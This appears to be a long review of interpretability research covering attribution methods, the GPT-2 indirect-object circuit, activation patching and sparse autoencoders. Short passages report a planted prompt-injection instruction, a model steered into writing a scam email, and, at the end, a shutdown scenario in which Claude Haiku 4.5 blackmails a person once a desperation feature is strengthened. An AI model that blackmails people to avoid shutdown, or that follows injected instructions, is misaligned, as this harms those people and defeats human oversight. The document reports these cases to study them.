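The second dispute is about whether scores depend on the model. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues proposed "sanity checks" for methods that highlight the important pixels of an image. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random ones and recalculated the highlights. The highlights from plain gradients changed, as they should. Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, highlighted almost the same pixels, so they mostly traced edges in the image. Yona and Greenfeld replied in 2021 that the image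 tasks themselves could account for some of these failures, since an object's outline may look important to almost any network. Passing the check shows only that a method's scores depend on the model, not that they are correct.

The third concerns attention weights, which are convenient to use as an explanation because the model has already calculated them. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace studied text classifiers that each had one attention layer on top of a recurrent network, an older design. They found that the weights agreed only weakly with gradients and leave-one-out scores, and they could often find very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each example, without showing that a trained model would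 produce them. They also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false. On some datasets, though, they found that classifiers worked about as well with equal weights on every word, so attention could explain little there.

Attention is also hard to interpret in a modern transformer because, after a few layers, the activation at one word contains information from earlier words as well. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues added up attention over all heads and layers, the result came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Microsoft's smaller Phi-3-mini. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) combines the two approaches by using deletions to learn how much weight to give each head. Attention can then replace deletions and takes less computation, but it has to be calibrated for each model.

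### Long prompts and long answers

When the output is a paragraph, researchers usually hold its wording fixed and score its log-probability:

F = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_L | x, y₁ … y_{L−1})

Here x is the prompt and y₁ to y_L are the tokens of the answer. To explain one sentence, they add up only that sentence's terms and leave the earlier part of the answer in place. If deleting a source lowers F by 0.69, the answer becomes half as likely.

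Testing an attribution against one fixed wording of the answer can mislead, because the model might have made the same claim in other words. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) instead prompts the model with only the selected sentences, then with everything except them, and checks whether the original claim still follows from what the model writes. This also works for commercial models that do not return probabilities.

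Attribution methods differ greatly in how much computation they need. For a context of 98 sentences, leave-one-out needs 98 extra runs. Exact Shapley values would need one run for every subset of sentences, or about 3 × 10²⁹ runs, and *TracLLM* reports that Shapley-type methods are computationally demanding, inaccurate or both on long contexts. Using a smaller model in place of the large one reduces the computation, but *AttriBoT* (2024) found that the resulting scores were less faithful to the large model. Methods that explain one output token at a time become slower as the answer gets longer. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a time of more than ten hours for integrated gradients on a single answer of 5,000 tokens.

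Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on summaries of news articles and on questions about Wikipedia articles and sets of documents. With 32 runs per response, it matched or beat attention, gradients and leave-one-out at finding sentences whose removal made the model's statement less likely. It also ranked a planted malicious instruction as the most influential sentence more than 95% of the time, though this is an easy case because a successful attack means that one sentence controls the output.

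### When the model reasons first

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the answer then depends mostly on those steps. Pan and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, an open model, long texts in which it had to find several scattered items. They compared its direct answers with its answers after reasoning, in cases where both were correct. As the reasoning grew longer, its share of the attribution rose from about 80% to over 90%. The share of relevant input tokens that ranked in the top 10% of attribution scores fell from 26% to below 10%. The scores were arguably correct, because the last step of a calculation determines the answer, but they did little to identify which part of the prompt mattered.

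The natural solution is to trace the reasoning back as well. Walker and Ewetz score the influence of every earlier sentence on each sentence the model writes, set negative scores to zero, and rescale the rest so that they add up to one. They then multiply along each path. If an answer owes 0.9 of its score to a reasoning step, and that step owes everything to the third sentence of the prompt, the third sentence receives 0.9. With all the direct scores in a matrix A, the total over paths of every length is

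Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix.

One test of tracing used arithmetic problems padded with the sentence "Unrelated sentence." A relevant sentence counted as covered if it received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the attribution. When scores came from deleting sentences, tracing raised coverage on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 0.24 to 0.42. Across all methods and models, tracing improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, but the highest coverage was only 0.64. The measure is a little strict, because a model need not rely equally on every sentence in a problem. Dropping negative scores also removes any record of words that counted against the answer.

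Pan and colleagues' method, FlashTrace, saves time by treating a whole stretch of output as a single target. It then repeats the calculation with the most influential reasoning tokens as the new target. For a 5,000-token output, it took under 20 seconds, while the fastest alternative took more than 38 minutes.

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, keep the negative scores. They run the model twice on the same fixed answer, once with the real prompt and once with the words under study masked, and then work backwards through the network. A gradient would give the slope of each operation at one point. DeltaTrace uses the slope of the straight line between the two runs:

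slope = (output with prompt − output with mask) / (input with prompt − input with mask)

Because these slopes reproduce the observed change at each step, the word scores add up exactly to the change in F. The calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Although these scores add up correctly, they, like Shapley values, don't show the effect of deleting a single word.

On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace found more of the relevant text than FlashTrace in all ten retrieval and variable-tracking tasks, but it did much worse as tasks became harder. Limited to 10% of the tokens, it recovered 67% of the evidence when the question required two items and 14% when it required eight.

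Comparisons between methods are less reliable than such figures suggest. Pan and colleagues tested two methods on a task in which the model follows chains of variable assignments through a long text. They reported that FlashTrace recovered 69.8% of the relevant tokens, while an older method, Information Flow Routes, recovered 13.6%. When Liang and colleagues ran both methods on the same task, FlashTrace recovered 72.4% and Information Flow Routes 81.2%. Their set-up differed in some details, which evidently affected the results more than the choice of method did.

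### How to test the scores

When researchers don't know in advance which sentences are relevant, they test attribution by deletion. They mask the highest-scoring parts of the prompt first, a few at a time, and track the probability of the original answer. If the probability falls quickly, the answer depended on the text that scored highest. A common measure, called RISE, is the area under the curve of this probability, so lower is better. On competition mathematics problems, Liang and colleagues report 0.232 for DeltaTrace, 0.349 for FlashTrace and 0.354 for Information Flow Routes. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) compares gradient methods with a different deletion test, and its new methods beat the established ones in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

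In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found a flaw in a softer version of the test, which keeps each word with a probability equal to its score. A method that gives every word a high score keeps more of the prompt, so the model's output changes less and the method looks better. Huang and Chan rescaled the scores so that every method kept the same expected number of words. After that, no method was consistently best at finding a small set of words sufficient for the output.

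A model that has never seen masked text may also react to the blanks rather than to the missing information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore sets two conditions for faithful attribution. The scores must predict what happens when someone changes the input, and the model's training must have included inputs changed in that way. Few chatbots meet the second condition for masked text. ContextCite deletes whole sentences instead, which at least leaves a prompt that a person might have written.

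Asking the model what it relied on takes less computation. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) compares the model's reports with whether each piece of information actually influenced the answer. It counts both omissions and false claims of influence. A model that always, never or randomly reports influence scores 0.50 on its scale.

### From words to a belief about the user

Attribution is harder in a conversation, because a remark in the first message may influence one reply, which then influences a later one. *Tokengeist* (2026) hypothesizes that ordinary attribution can find the relevant nearby text but misses such chains, so it traces them back through earlier turns.

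When the evidence for a characteristic is spread across many words, as with limited proficiency in English, each word may score near zero. Deleting a word to measure its effect can also make a sentence ungrammatical, which gives the model new evidence of limited proficiency.

Even accurate scores do not show what the model inferred about the user. Suppose the user who mentioned the school run asks for a campsite, and the model recommends one with a playground. Deleting "school run" makes that recommendation much less likely, so the phrase gets a high score. The model may have inferred that the user is a parent and chosen a campsite for a family, or it may have linked schools to playgrounds without inferring anything about the user. The score would be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, a researcher has to examine the activations between the prompt and the recommendation, for instance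 by applying attribution to internal features as well as words.

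## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2: a full account of one small task

GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, has 117 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 attention heads. It usually gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John" as the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this behavior to a circuit of 26 of the 144 heads. Researchers still use the circuit to test new methods.

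Wang and colleagues made their prompts from 15 sentence templates and 100 first names, each a single token. They measured the model's preference with the logit difference. A logit is a token's score before softmax:

logit difference = logit("Mary") − logit("John")

The average logit difference was 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John", and the model preferred the right name in 99.3% of prompts. The right name had an average probability of only 49%, because the model could also continue with something other than a name. The logit difference ignores those continuations, so the circuit explains how the model chooses between the two names, but not why it produces a name at all.

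A person could solve the task in three steps:

1. Find every name in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

Wang and colleagues argued that the heads carry out roughly this procedure.

### Activation patching

Their evidence came mainly from activation patching, which works as follows:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and record the logit difference.
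2. Run it on a matched prompt, which has the same structure but different names, and save the activation of one component, such as the output of one head at the last token.
3. Run the original prompt again with the saved activation in place of that component's own, and let the model compute everything after it as usual.

The effect of the component is the change in the logit difference:

effect = logit difference in step 1 − logit difference in step 3

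A large effect means the component carried information that differs between the prompts, and the model used that information. Whatever the prompts have in common stays the same after the swap, so the choice of matched prompt determines what the experiment can detect. Wang and colleagues mostly used matched prompts with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". These keep the grammar but repeat no name.

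Swapping a head's output also changes every later head that takes it as input. To isolate direct effects, Wang and colleagues developed path patching, which holds all the other heads at their original values while the change passes to a chosen destination. They could then identify the heads that affect the output directly, then the heads that affect those, and so on back to the start of the prompt.

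### What the heads do

Three heads in layers 9 and 10 (counting from 0) raised the score of "Mary" most. At the last token, these "name mover" heads put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the correct name. They also copy names in general. When Wang and colleagues passed a name through one of them, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

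The name movers attend to "Mary" because of four "S-inhibition" heads in layers 7 and 8 (S stands for the subject, John). These heads change the name movers' queries so that less attention goes to "John". They could do this by transmitting the name itself or its position. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in the heads' outputs from prompts where one or both had changed. The resulting logit difference was roughly

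2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Here, position is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is reversed. Name is 1 if the name signal is correct, 0 if it concerns an unrelated name and −1 if it is reversed. Patching these four heads from "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" kept the name signal correct but reversed the position signal. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now gave "John" the higher logit. The heads' main signal is therefore closer to "avoid the second name" than to "avoid John".

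The position signal comes from heads that detect the repeated name. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John". Induction heads attend to "went", the word after the first "John", using information that previous token heads have stored there about the preceding word. Induction heads normally help continue a repeated sequence, but in this circuit their output indicates the position of the first "John".

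| Class of head | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Record "John" at the word that follows it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Link the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | 4 | Link the second "John" to the word after the first |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of "Mary" |
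| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over when the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. They removed all three name movers to check that no others existed, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They suspected that the model had developed backups because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off some activations. Because of this redundancy, a null result from an ablation is only weak evidence that a component doesn't matter. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, point out that McGrath and colleagues found the same problem in large language models. The role of the negative heads is less clear, but Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

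### Three tests of the circuit

Wang and colleagues set three criteria for a good circuit. The first, faithfulness, requires the circuit alone to perform as well as the full model. To test this, they replaced the output of everything outside the circuit, except the MLPs, with its average over the three-name prompts, a method called mean ablation. The circuit's logit difference was 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56.

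A circuit can pass this test with important parts missing. A simpler version, with 13 heads and no backup or negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the full circuit did. The second criterion, completeness, therefore requires the circuit C and the model M to stay similar when both lose the same set of heads K:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

where F is the average logit difference. The 26-head circuit did well when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. But when Wang and colleagues searched for the most damaging sets, the gap reached 3.09, which happens to be 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not explain them.

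The third criterion, minimality, requires every head to matter in at least one situation. For example, after three of the four S-inhibition heads were removed, removing the fourth reduced the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. Every head passed, although some changed the result by only about 1% of the original logit difference. The circuit is minimal and, on average, faithful, but it is incomplete.

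### Changed prompts

The three-step procedure cannot work if both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Repeating "John" instead did not raise the error rate, so Wang and colleagues had correctly predicted a weakness from the circuit. But the model still ranked the right name higher in most cases, which the procedure doesn't explain.

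Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit by itself on similar prompts:

| Times "Mary" appears | Logit difference, model | Logit difference, circuit | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit did better than the model it was supposed to explain, but this was an artefact of the test. In the original circuit, only the second "John" had a connection to the heads that detect repetition, and the test cut all other connections to them. The repeated "Mary" therefore could not reach these heads, and the circuit always suppressed "John". In the full model, some of the heads responded to both repetitions.

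Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits for these prompts and found the same 26 heads, with 10 extra connections when "Mary" appeared twice and 20 when it appeared three times. These circuits recovered a little under 80% of the model's logit difference. One early head attended mostly to whichever name came first, and the model did better when that name was "Mary". So the components carried over to new prompts better than the three-step description did. Which name the model suppresses seems to depend on competing signals, and the original prompts contained only one of them.

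### What the 87% depends on

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the faithfulness test with small changes. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, at the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%. Scores fell when they replaced activations with those from another prompt rather than with an average, or when they ablated at every token position. Some combinations of choices gave scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit scored the wrong name above the correct one.

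Scores for individual prompts also varied widely around the average, with an interquartile range of up to 50 percentage points and a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. Averaging each prompt's percentage gives a much higher score than dividing one average by the other.

Some of these choices change what the test measures. Setting a head's output to zero also deletes information that all the prompts share, such as the fact that a name should come next, whereas mean ablation preserves it. Zero ablation therefore suits a researcher who wants the circuit to include the decision to write a name, and mean ablation suits one who wants only the choice between names. For this reason, Miller and colleagues argue that a correct circuit is defined only when the researcher specifies both the prompts and the ablation. The 87% is a sound result for one specific test, but it doesn't mean that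 Wang and colleagues explained 87% of the model's behaviour.

### Patching a direction instead of a whole component

A head or MLP may carry several kinds of information at once, so researchers also patch single directions. They replace only the part of an activation that lies along a direction v:

patched activation = b + (v · a − v · b) v

where b is the activation from the current prompt, a is the one from the matched prompt and v has length 1. Makelov and colleagues showed how this can mislead, using a network with three hidden numbers. For an input x, the hidden numbers are (x, 0, x), and the output is

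0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

Only the third number carries the input to the output. The first has no effect on the output, and the second is 0 for every input. Suppose we patch from input 5 into input 1 along a direction that mixes the first two numbers equally. The hidden numbers change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for input 5, although neither of the first two numbers normally carries the signal. The patch works because the first number varies with the input, and patching along the mixed direction transfers part of that variation to the second number, which can affect the output.

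Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They looked for the position signal in an MLP that contributes little to the circuit, using distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. Patching along the resulting direction removed 46.7% of the logit difference. After they deleted the direction's disconnected part, which cannot affect the MLP's output, patching removed only 13.5%. Patching the entire MLP activation made the model slightly more confident in the right name. They even found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's parameters with random numbers. In the residual stream, by contrast, a direction for the position signal passed the same checks. Patching along it removed 140.7% of the logit difference, or 127.5% without its disconnected part, and patching the whole activation removed 123.6%.

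Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to calling this an illusion. They showed that in the three-number network, even the third number fails the check for disconnected parts, because patching from 5 into 1 after the deletion gives 1.8 instead of 5. The check can therefore reject a good direction. They also noted that the MLP direction changed the model's preferred name in at most 4.2% of cases, which they considered a failure to find any structure. On either reading, the 46.7% is not evidence that GPT-2 normally uses this MLP to carry the position signal.

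### Larger models and automatic searches

Finding the circuit by hand took a lot of work. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues automated the search with ACDC, a method that starts at the output and works backwards, ablating each connection in turn and keeping those that matter. That same year, Lieberum and colleagues applied activation patching to a far larger model, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, to study how it answers multiple-choice questions.

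Testing every connection takes too long in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from a gradient instead:

estimated effect ≈ (original activation − matched activation) · gradient of the logit difference

This has the same weakness as the gradient scores for words, and newer versions use integrated gradients to reduce it.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compared such methods on four tasks: indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. For each method they built circuits of increasing size, from 0.1% of the model's connections upwards, and calculated

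faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit)

where each term is a logit difference. One of their two summary scores is the average distance of this value from 1 across all the sizes, so 0 is best. For Llama-3.1-8B, the method that did best overall scored 0.01 on indirect objects, 0.00 on arithmetic, 0.14 on colours, and 0.11 and 0.22 on easy and hard science questions. Random circuits scored about 0.74. Automatic searches therefore work on models about 70 times the size of GPT-2 small, although less well on the more realistic questions. The benchmark also includes a small model trained to contain a known circuit. There, the best method identified the right connections with an AUROC of 0.81, so a faithful circuit may still include the wrong parts.

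A second track tests whether researchers can locate a step in a calculation. For 17 + 25, the step might be carrying the 1. If they patch in the corresponding activation from 30 + 47, which has no carry, the answer should change from 42 to 32. With distributed alignment search, such patches worked up to 65% of the time for the carry in Llama, and up to 100% for the answer to a colour question. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than individual entries of the activation.

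A later competition on the benchmark had no clear winner (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). Combining several methods helped, as did dropping connections whose effect changed sign between samples. But the team that dropped them scored 0.45 on Llama's colour questions, where a simple baseline scored 0.09, and nobody submitted a circuit for the hard science questions. Nonlinear searches improved results on the second track, but Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods might find variables that the model doesn't contain, just as a powerful probe can learn its task by itself.

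Size may be less of an obstacle than researchers expected. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared three kinds of circuit, including this one, in models of six sizes, from 160 million to 7 billion parameters, and found that a model's architecture predicted the shape of its circuits better than its size did. Most methods still start from scratch for each model and task. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes an early attempt to train a network on known circuits to predict new ones.

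All these methods locate a circuit without explaining what its parts do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) says that explaining them still largely requires human analysis, and proposes the first benchmark for AI agents that attempt it. The indirect-object circuit is now too well known to be a good test of such agents. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the main classes of heads, apparently from memory, but wrongly credits the discovery to Anthropic instead of Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley.

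### Why this task allowed such a detailed account

The task reduces the model's behaviour to a choice between two tokens, which a single number can measure. Changing the names produces matched prompts with every other word in the same place. The model nearly always prefers the right name, and a simple procedure can solve the task, which gives researchers an idea of what to look for. The model has only 144 heads, so Wang and colleagues could also test each one. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task, partly because success is easy to score and the prompts vary in controlled ways.

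Even under these conditions, the account covers only part of the computation. Wang and colleagues did not work out what the MLPs contribute. Removing all the MLPs after the first layer changed the logit difference to −1.1, so the heads cannot do the task without them. Later studies have tried to include MLPs by building circuits from learned features.

For other behaviours, researchers have to create these conditions themselves. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) studies anchoring, the tendency of a number mentioned earlier to pull an estimate towards it. Before searching for a circuit, it had to choose a measure of anchoring and check that the measure tracked the behaviour. When the variable being studied is a user's language proficiency, even a matched prompt is hard to make, because rewriting a learner's messages at a higher level also changes much else.

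## Sparse autoencoders: splitting activations into concepts, and whether it pays

Circuit analysis can show that an MLP matters for a task without showing what it computes. To explain the computation, researchers need to break the MLP's activations into parts that each mean something. Neurons were the obvious parts to try, but many researchers came to see them as too muddled to interpret. From 2023, much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which learn a new set of parts from the activations. Researchers have argued since early 2025 about whether SAEs are worth the effort, and in late 2026 several studies claimed that neurons could be interpreted after all.

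### Why single neurons seemed unreadable

Researchers usually describe a neuron by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. One neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and Anthropic (2023) used this one as an example when arguing that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding. Language models have polysemantic neurons too. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, Geva and colleagues found in 2020 that neurons in a small language model responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average.

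The leading explanation was superposition. On this hypothesis, a model has more concepts to represent than it has numbers in an activation, so it gives each concept a direction and lets the directions overlap. Suppose an activation has only two numbers and the model has to store three concepts: chess, rain and tax. It can space the three directions evenly, 120 degrees apart:

chess = (1, 0)

rain = (−0.5, 0.87)

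tax = (−0.5, −0.87)

The activation is the sum of the directions of the concepts present. A later layer detects a concept by taking the dot product of the activation with that concept's direction, as a linear probe would, and setting any negative result to zero.

| Concepts present | Activation | Reading for chess | Reading for rain | Reading for tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
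| Rain | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Chess and rain | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme works perfectly for one concept at a time, gives weak readings for two, and fails completely for three. It therefore suits sparse concepts, meaning ones that are each absent from most texts. Neither of the two numbers can be interpreted by itself, since the first is −0.5 for both rain and tax. Real models use many more numbers. With 4,096 of them, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/64, compared with 1/2 here, so a model could store many more than 4,096 concepts with little interference.

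*Toy Models of Superposition*, published in 2022 in Anthropic's online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, showed that small networks learn such arrangements when their inputs are sparse enough. One of them had to represent 400 features with 30 neurons, according to *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*. These results don't establish that large language models do the same, because a neuron might also respond to several things for reasons unrelated to a shortage of space.

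### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition is right, the directions are what a researcher wants to find. An SAE learns them from millions of activations without any labels. Its encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list f, with one value for each feature in the dictionary:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation as a weighted sum of feature directions:

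ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m + b_dec

Training adjusts both parts to reduce

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes the use of features, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. Each direction d has a fixed length of 1.

In the toy example, an SAE with the three concept directions as its dictionary can rebuild "rain" from one feature with a value of 1, at a penalty of λ. A dictionary of four features that point along the axes could rebuild the same activation exactly, but it would need values of 0.5 and 0.87, for a penalty of 1.37λ. The penalty therefore makes training favour the concept directions. It also makes the values slightly too small, because the loss for "rain" is lowest when the value is 1 − λ/2. Many newer SAEs avoid this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest values. *What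 Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method.

The reconstruction is never perfect, and the error can make the model much worse at predicting text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a model's activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction made it predict text only about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation.

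### Labelling features automatically

Nobody can read through millions of features, so language models do most of the labelling:

1. Software collects the passages on which a feature has its highest values.
2. A language model reads them and writes a short description, such as "mentions of suspension bridges".
3. Another model receives the description and some new passages, and predicts where the feature will be active. The label's score depends on how often it is right.

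*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents an open version of this process and reports that SAE features were much easier to describe than neurons, even when only the strongest neuron activations were kept. But Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, note that SAEs can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random parameters, so good labels do not guarantee that a model has learned anything. An average score that counts every feature equally can also mislead, because a dictionary may contain a few vague features that are active almost all the time but hardly affect the average. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, explored weighting each feature by how often it is active.

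A label also describes when a feature is active, which may be a poor guide to what it does. The May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both respond to the word "green". They came from a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates an MLP instead of rebuilding an activation. When the researchers asked the model for the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer from green to red, while suppressing the second had no effect. Suppressing the second did affect how the model wrote colour codes, changing the code for green from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

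The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar-looking features and asked which feature in each group would change a particular answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, it scored 0.457 when shown the passages that most activate each feature. Adding the tokens each feature promotes and the later features it connects to improved the score only to 0.355.

### Millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet

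Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* had split a layer of 512 neurons in a tiny language model into more than 4,000 features. In May 2024 the company applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models. Its researchers trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream at a middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token.

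Many of the features were very specific. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although the SAE's training data contained only text. Others responded to flattery, scam emails or bugs in code. To test whether the features affected behaviour, the researchers fixed individual features at chosen values while the model wrote. With the bridge feature at ten times its usual maximum, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to this version, which mentioned the bridge in answers on almost any subject. Raising the scam feature led the model to write a scam email, which it would normally refuse to do.

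These demonstrations are good evidence that some features influence the output, but the dictionary was far from complete. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were never active. The model could name all of London's boroughs, yet the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. They also chose which features to present, and did not show that steering worked better than asking the model to pretend to be a bridge.

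### Tests against prompts and probes

Wu, Arora and colleagues made that kind of comparison in January 2025 with AxBench. They took concepts from the labels of SAE features, which should have favoured SAEs, and tried to make two Gemma 2 models (2 and 9 billion parameters) include each concept in answers to unrelated instructions. A language model judged whether each answer contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The combined score ran from 0 to 2, and failing any one of the three made it 0. Prompting averaged about 0.89, compared with 0.24 for a direction calculated from the difference between average activations, and 0.17 for SAE features. The difference between averages detected concepts with an AUROC of about 0.94, against 0.70 for SAE features.

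Part of the problem was the choice of features. Later in 2025, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov reported that SAE steering improved two- to threefold when they picked features by their effect on the output. This fits the example of the two "green" features, and it means AxBench tested the features' labels as much as the dictionary.

Smith and colleagues chose a task a company might care about, detecting prompts with harmful intent. They reasoned that a classifier using a few meaningful features should be less likely than an ordinary probe to rely on accidental patterns, and so do better on unfamiliar data. They trained on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2 9B and tested on 3,850 from other sources, with different jailbreaks. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous question into capital letters.

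The ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A combination of about 20 features fit it and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite. Further training of the SAE on chat data closed about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse than one trained on the original activations, so the SAE was discarding relevant information. These and other negative results led the team to make SAE research a lower priority.

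A broader study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), found much the same. It used 113 yes-or-no classification tasks and created four conditions that might favor SAEs: few training examples, one label much rarer than the other, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. To see whether SAEs add anything to a researcher's existing tools, the team picked the best method for each task on validation data, first from ordinary classifiers alone and then with SAE probes included. SAE probes did best on some tasks, but including them did not consistently improve the results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds that better reconstruction, which SAE designers had been competing on, may be a poor guide to usefulness.

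### Finding what nobody has labelled

Marks, who had worked on the truth probes, objected that even a perfect SAE might fail such tests. An ordinary probe is trained on labelled examples of exactly the concept being tested, and there is no strong reason to expect a classifier limited to a few features to do better. One reader added that the model may use a slightly different concept from the benchmark's, in which case an SAE that found the model's own concept would do worse than a probe fitted to the benchmark's. Smith and colleagues accepted that harmful intent might not be a basic concept for the model, but thought a useful tool should still have come closer.

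The case for SAEs is stronger where nobody has suitable labels. Marks gave the example of a classifier that predicts people's occupations from short biographies and has learned to rely on gender. A researcher can look through the features and remove those about gender, without any data that separates gender from occupation. Deleting gendered words from the text also works well on this task, though, and Marks acknowledged that this made the demonstration less convincing. Smith and colleagues learned from their SAEs that harmful and harmless prompts in their data differed in formatting, such as ending in a bracket, but Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in datasets with simpler methods. Marks and one of the DeepMind researchers eventually agreed that SAEs, like clustering algorithms, are useful for suggesting what to look at but do not recover the model's true concepts.

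Du and colleagues used an SAE in this way to find what reinforcement learning had changed in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They trained a single dictionary on activations from before, during and after training, so that each feature kept its meaning throughout. The features that grew most concerned the layout of mathematical answers, such as breaks between steps. Adding these features' directions to the original model raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after reinforcement learning. The share of correct answers in any format changed much less. The short training run had therefore mostly taught the model to format answers it could already find. It would have been hard to train a probe for this without first guessing that layout mattered.

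Anthropic still used SAEs on its production models in 2026, usually to find features active in worrying transcripts, such as those for distress or awareness of being tested. Its researchers strengthened several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, in a scenario where the model can avoid a shutdown by blackmailing someone. The model normally recognises the test and refuses. Strengthening one of the features made it blackmail the person, while the others had no such effect.

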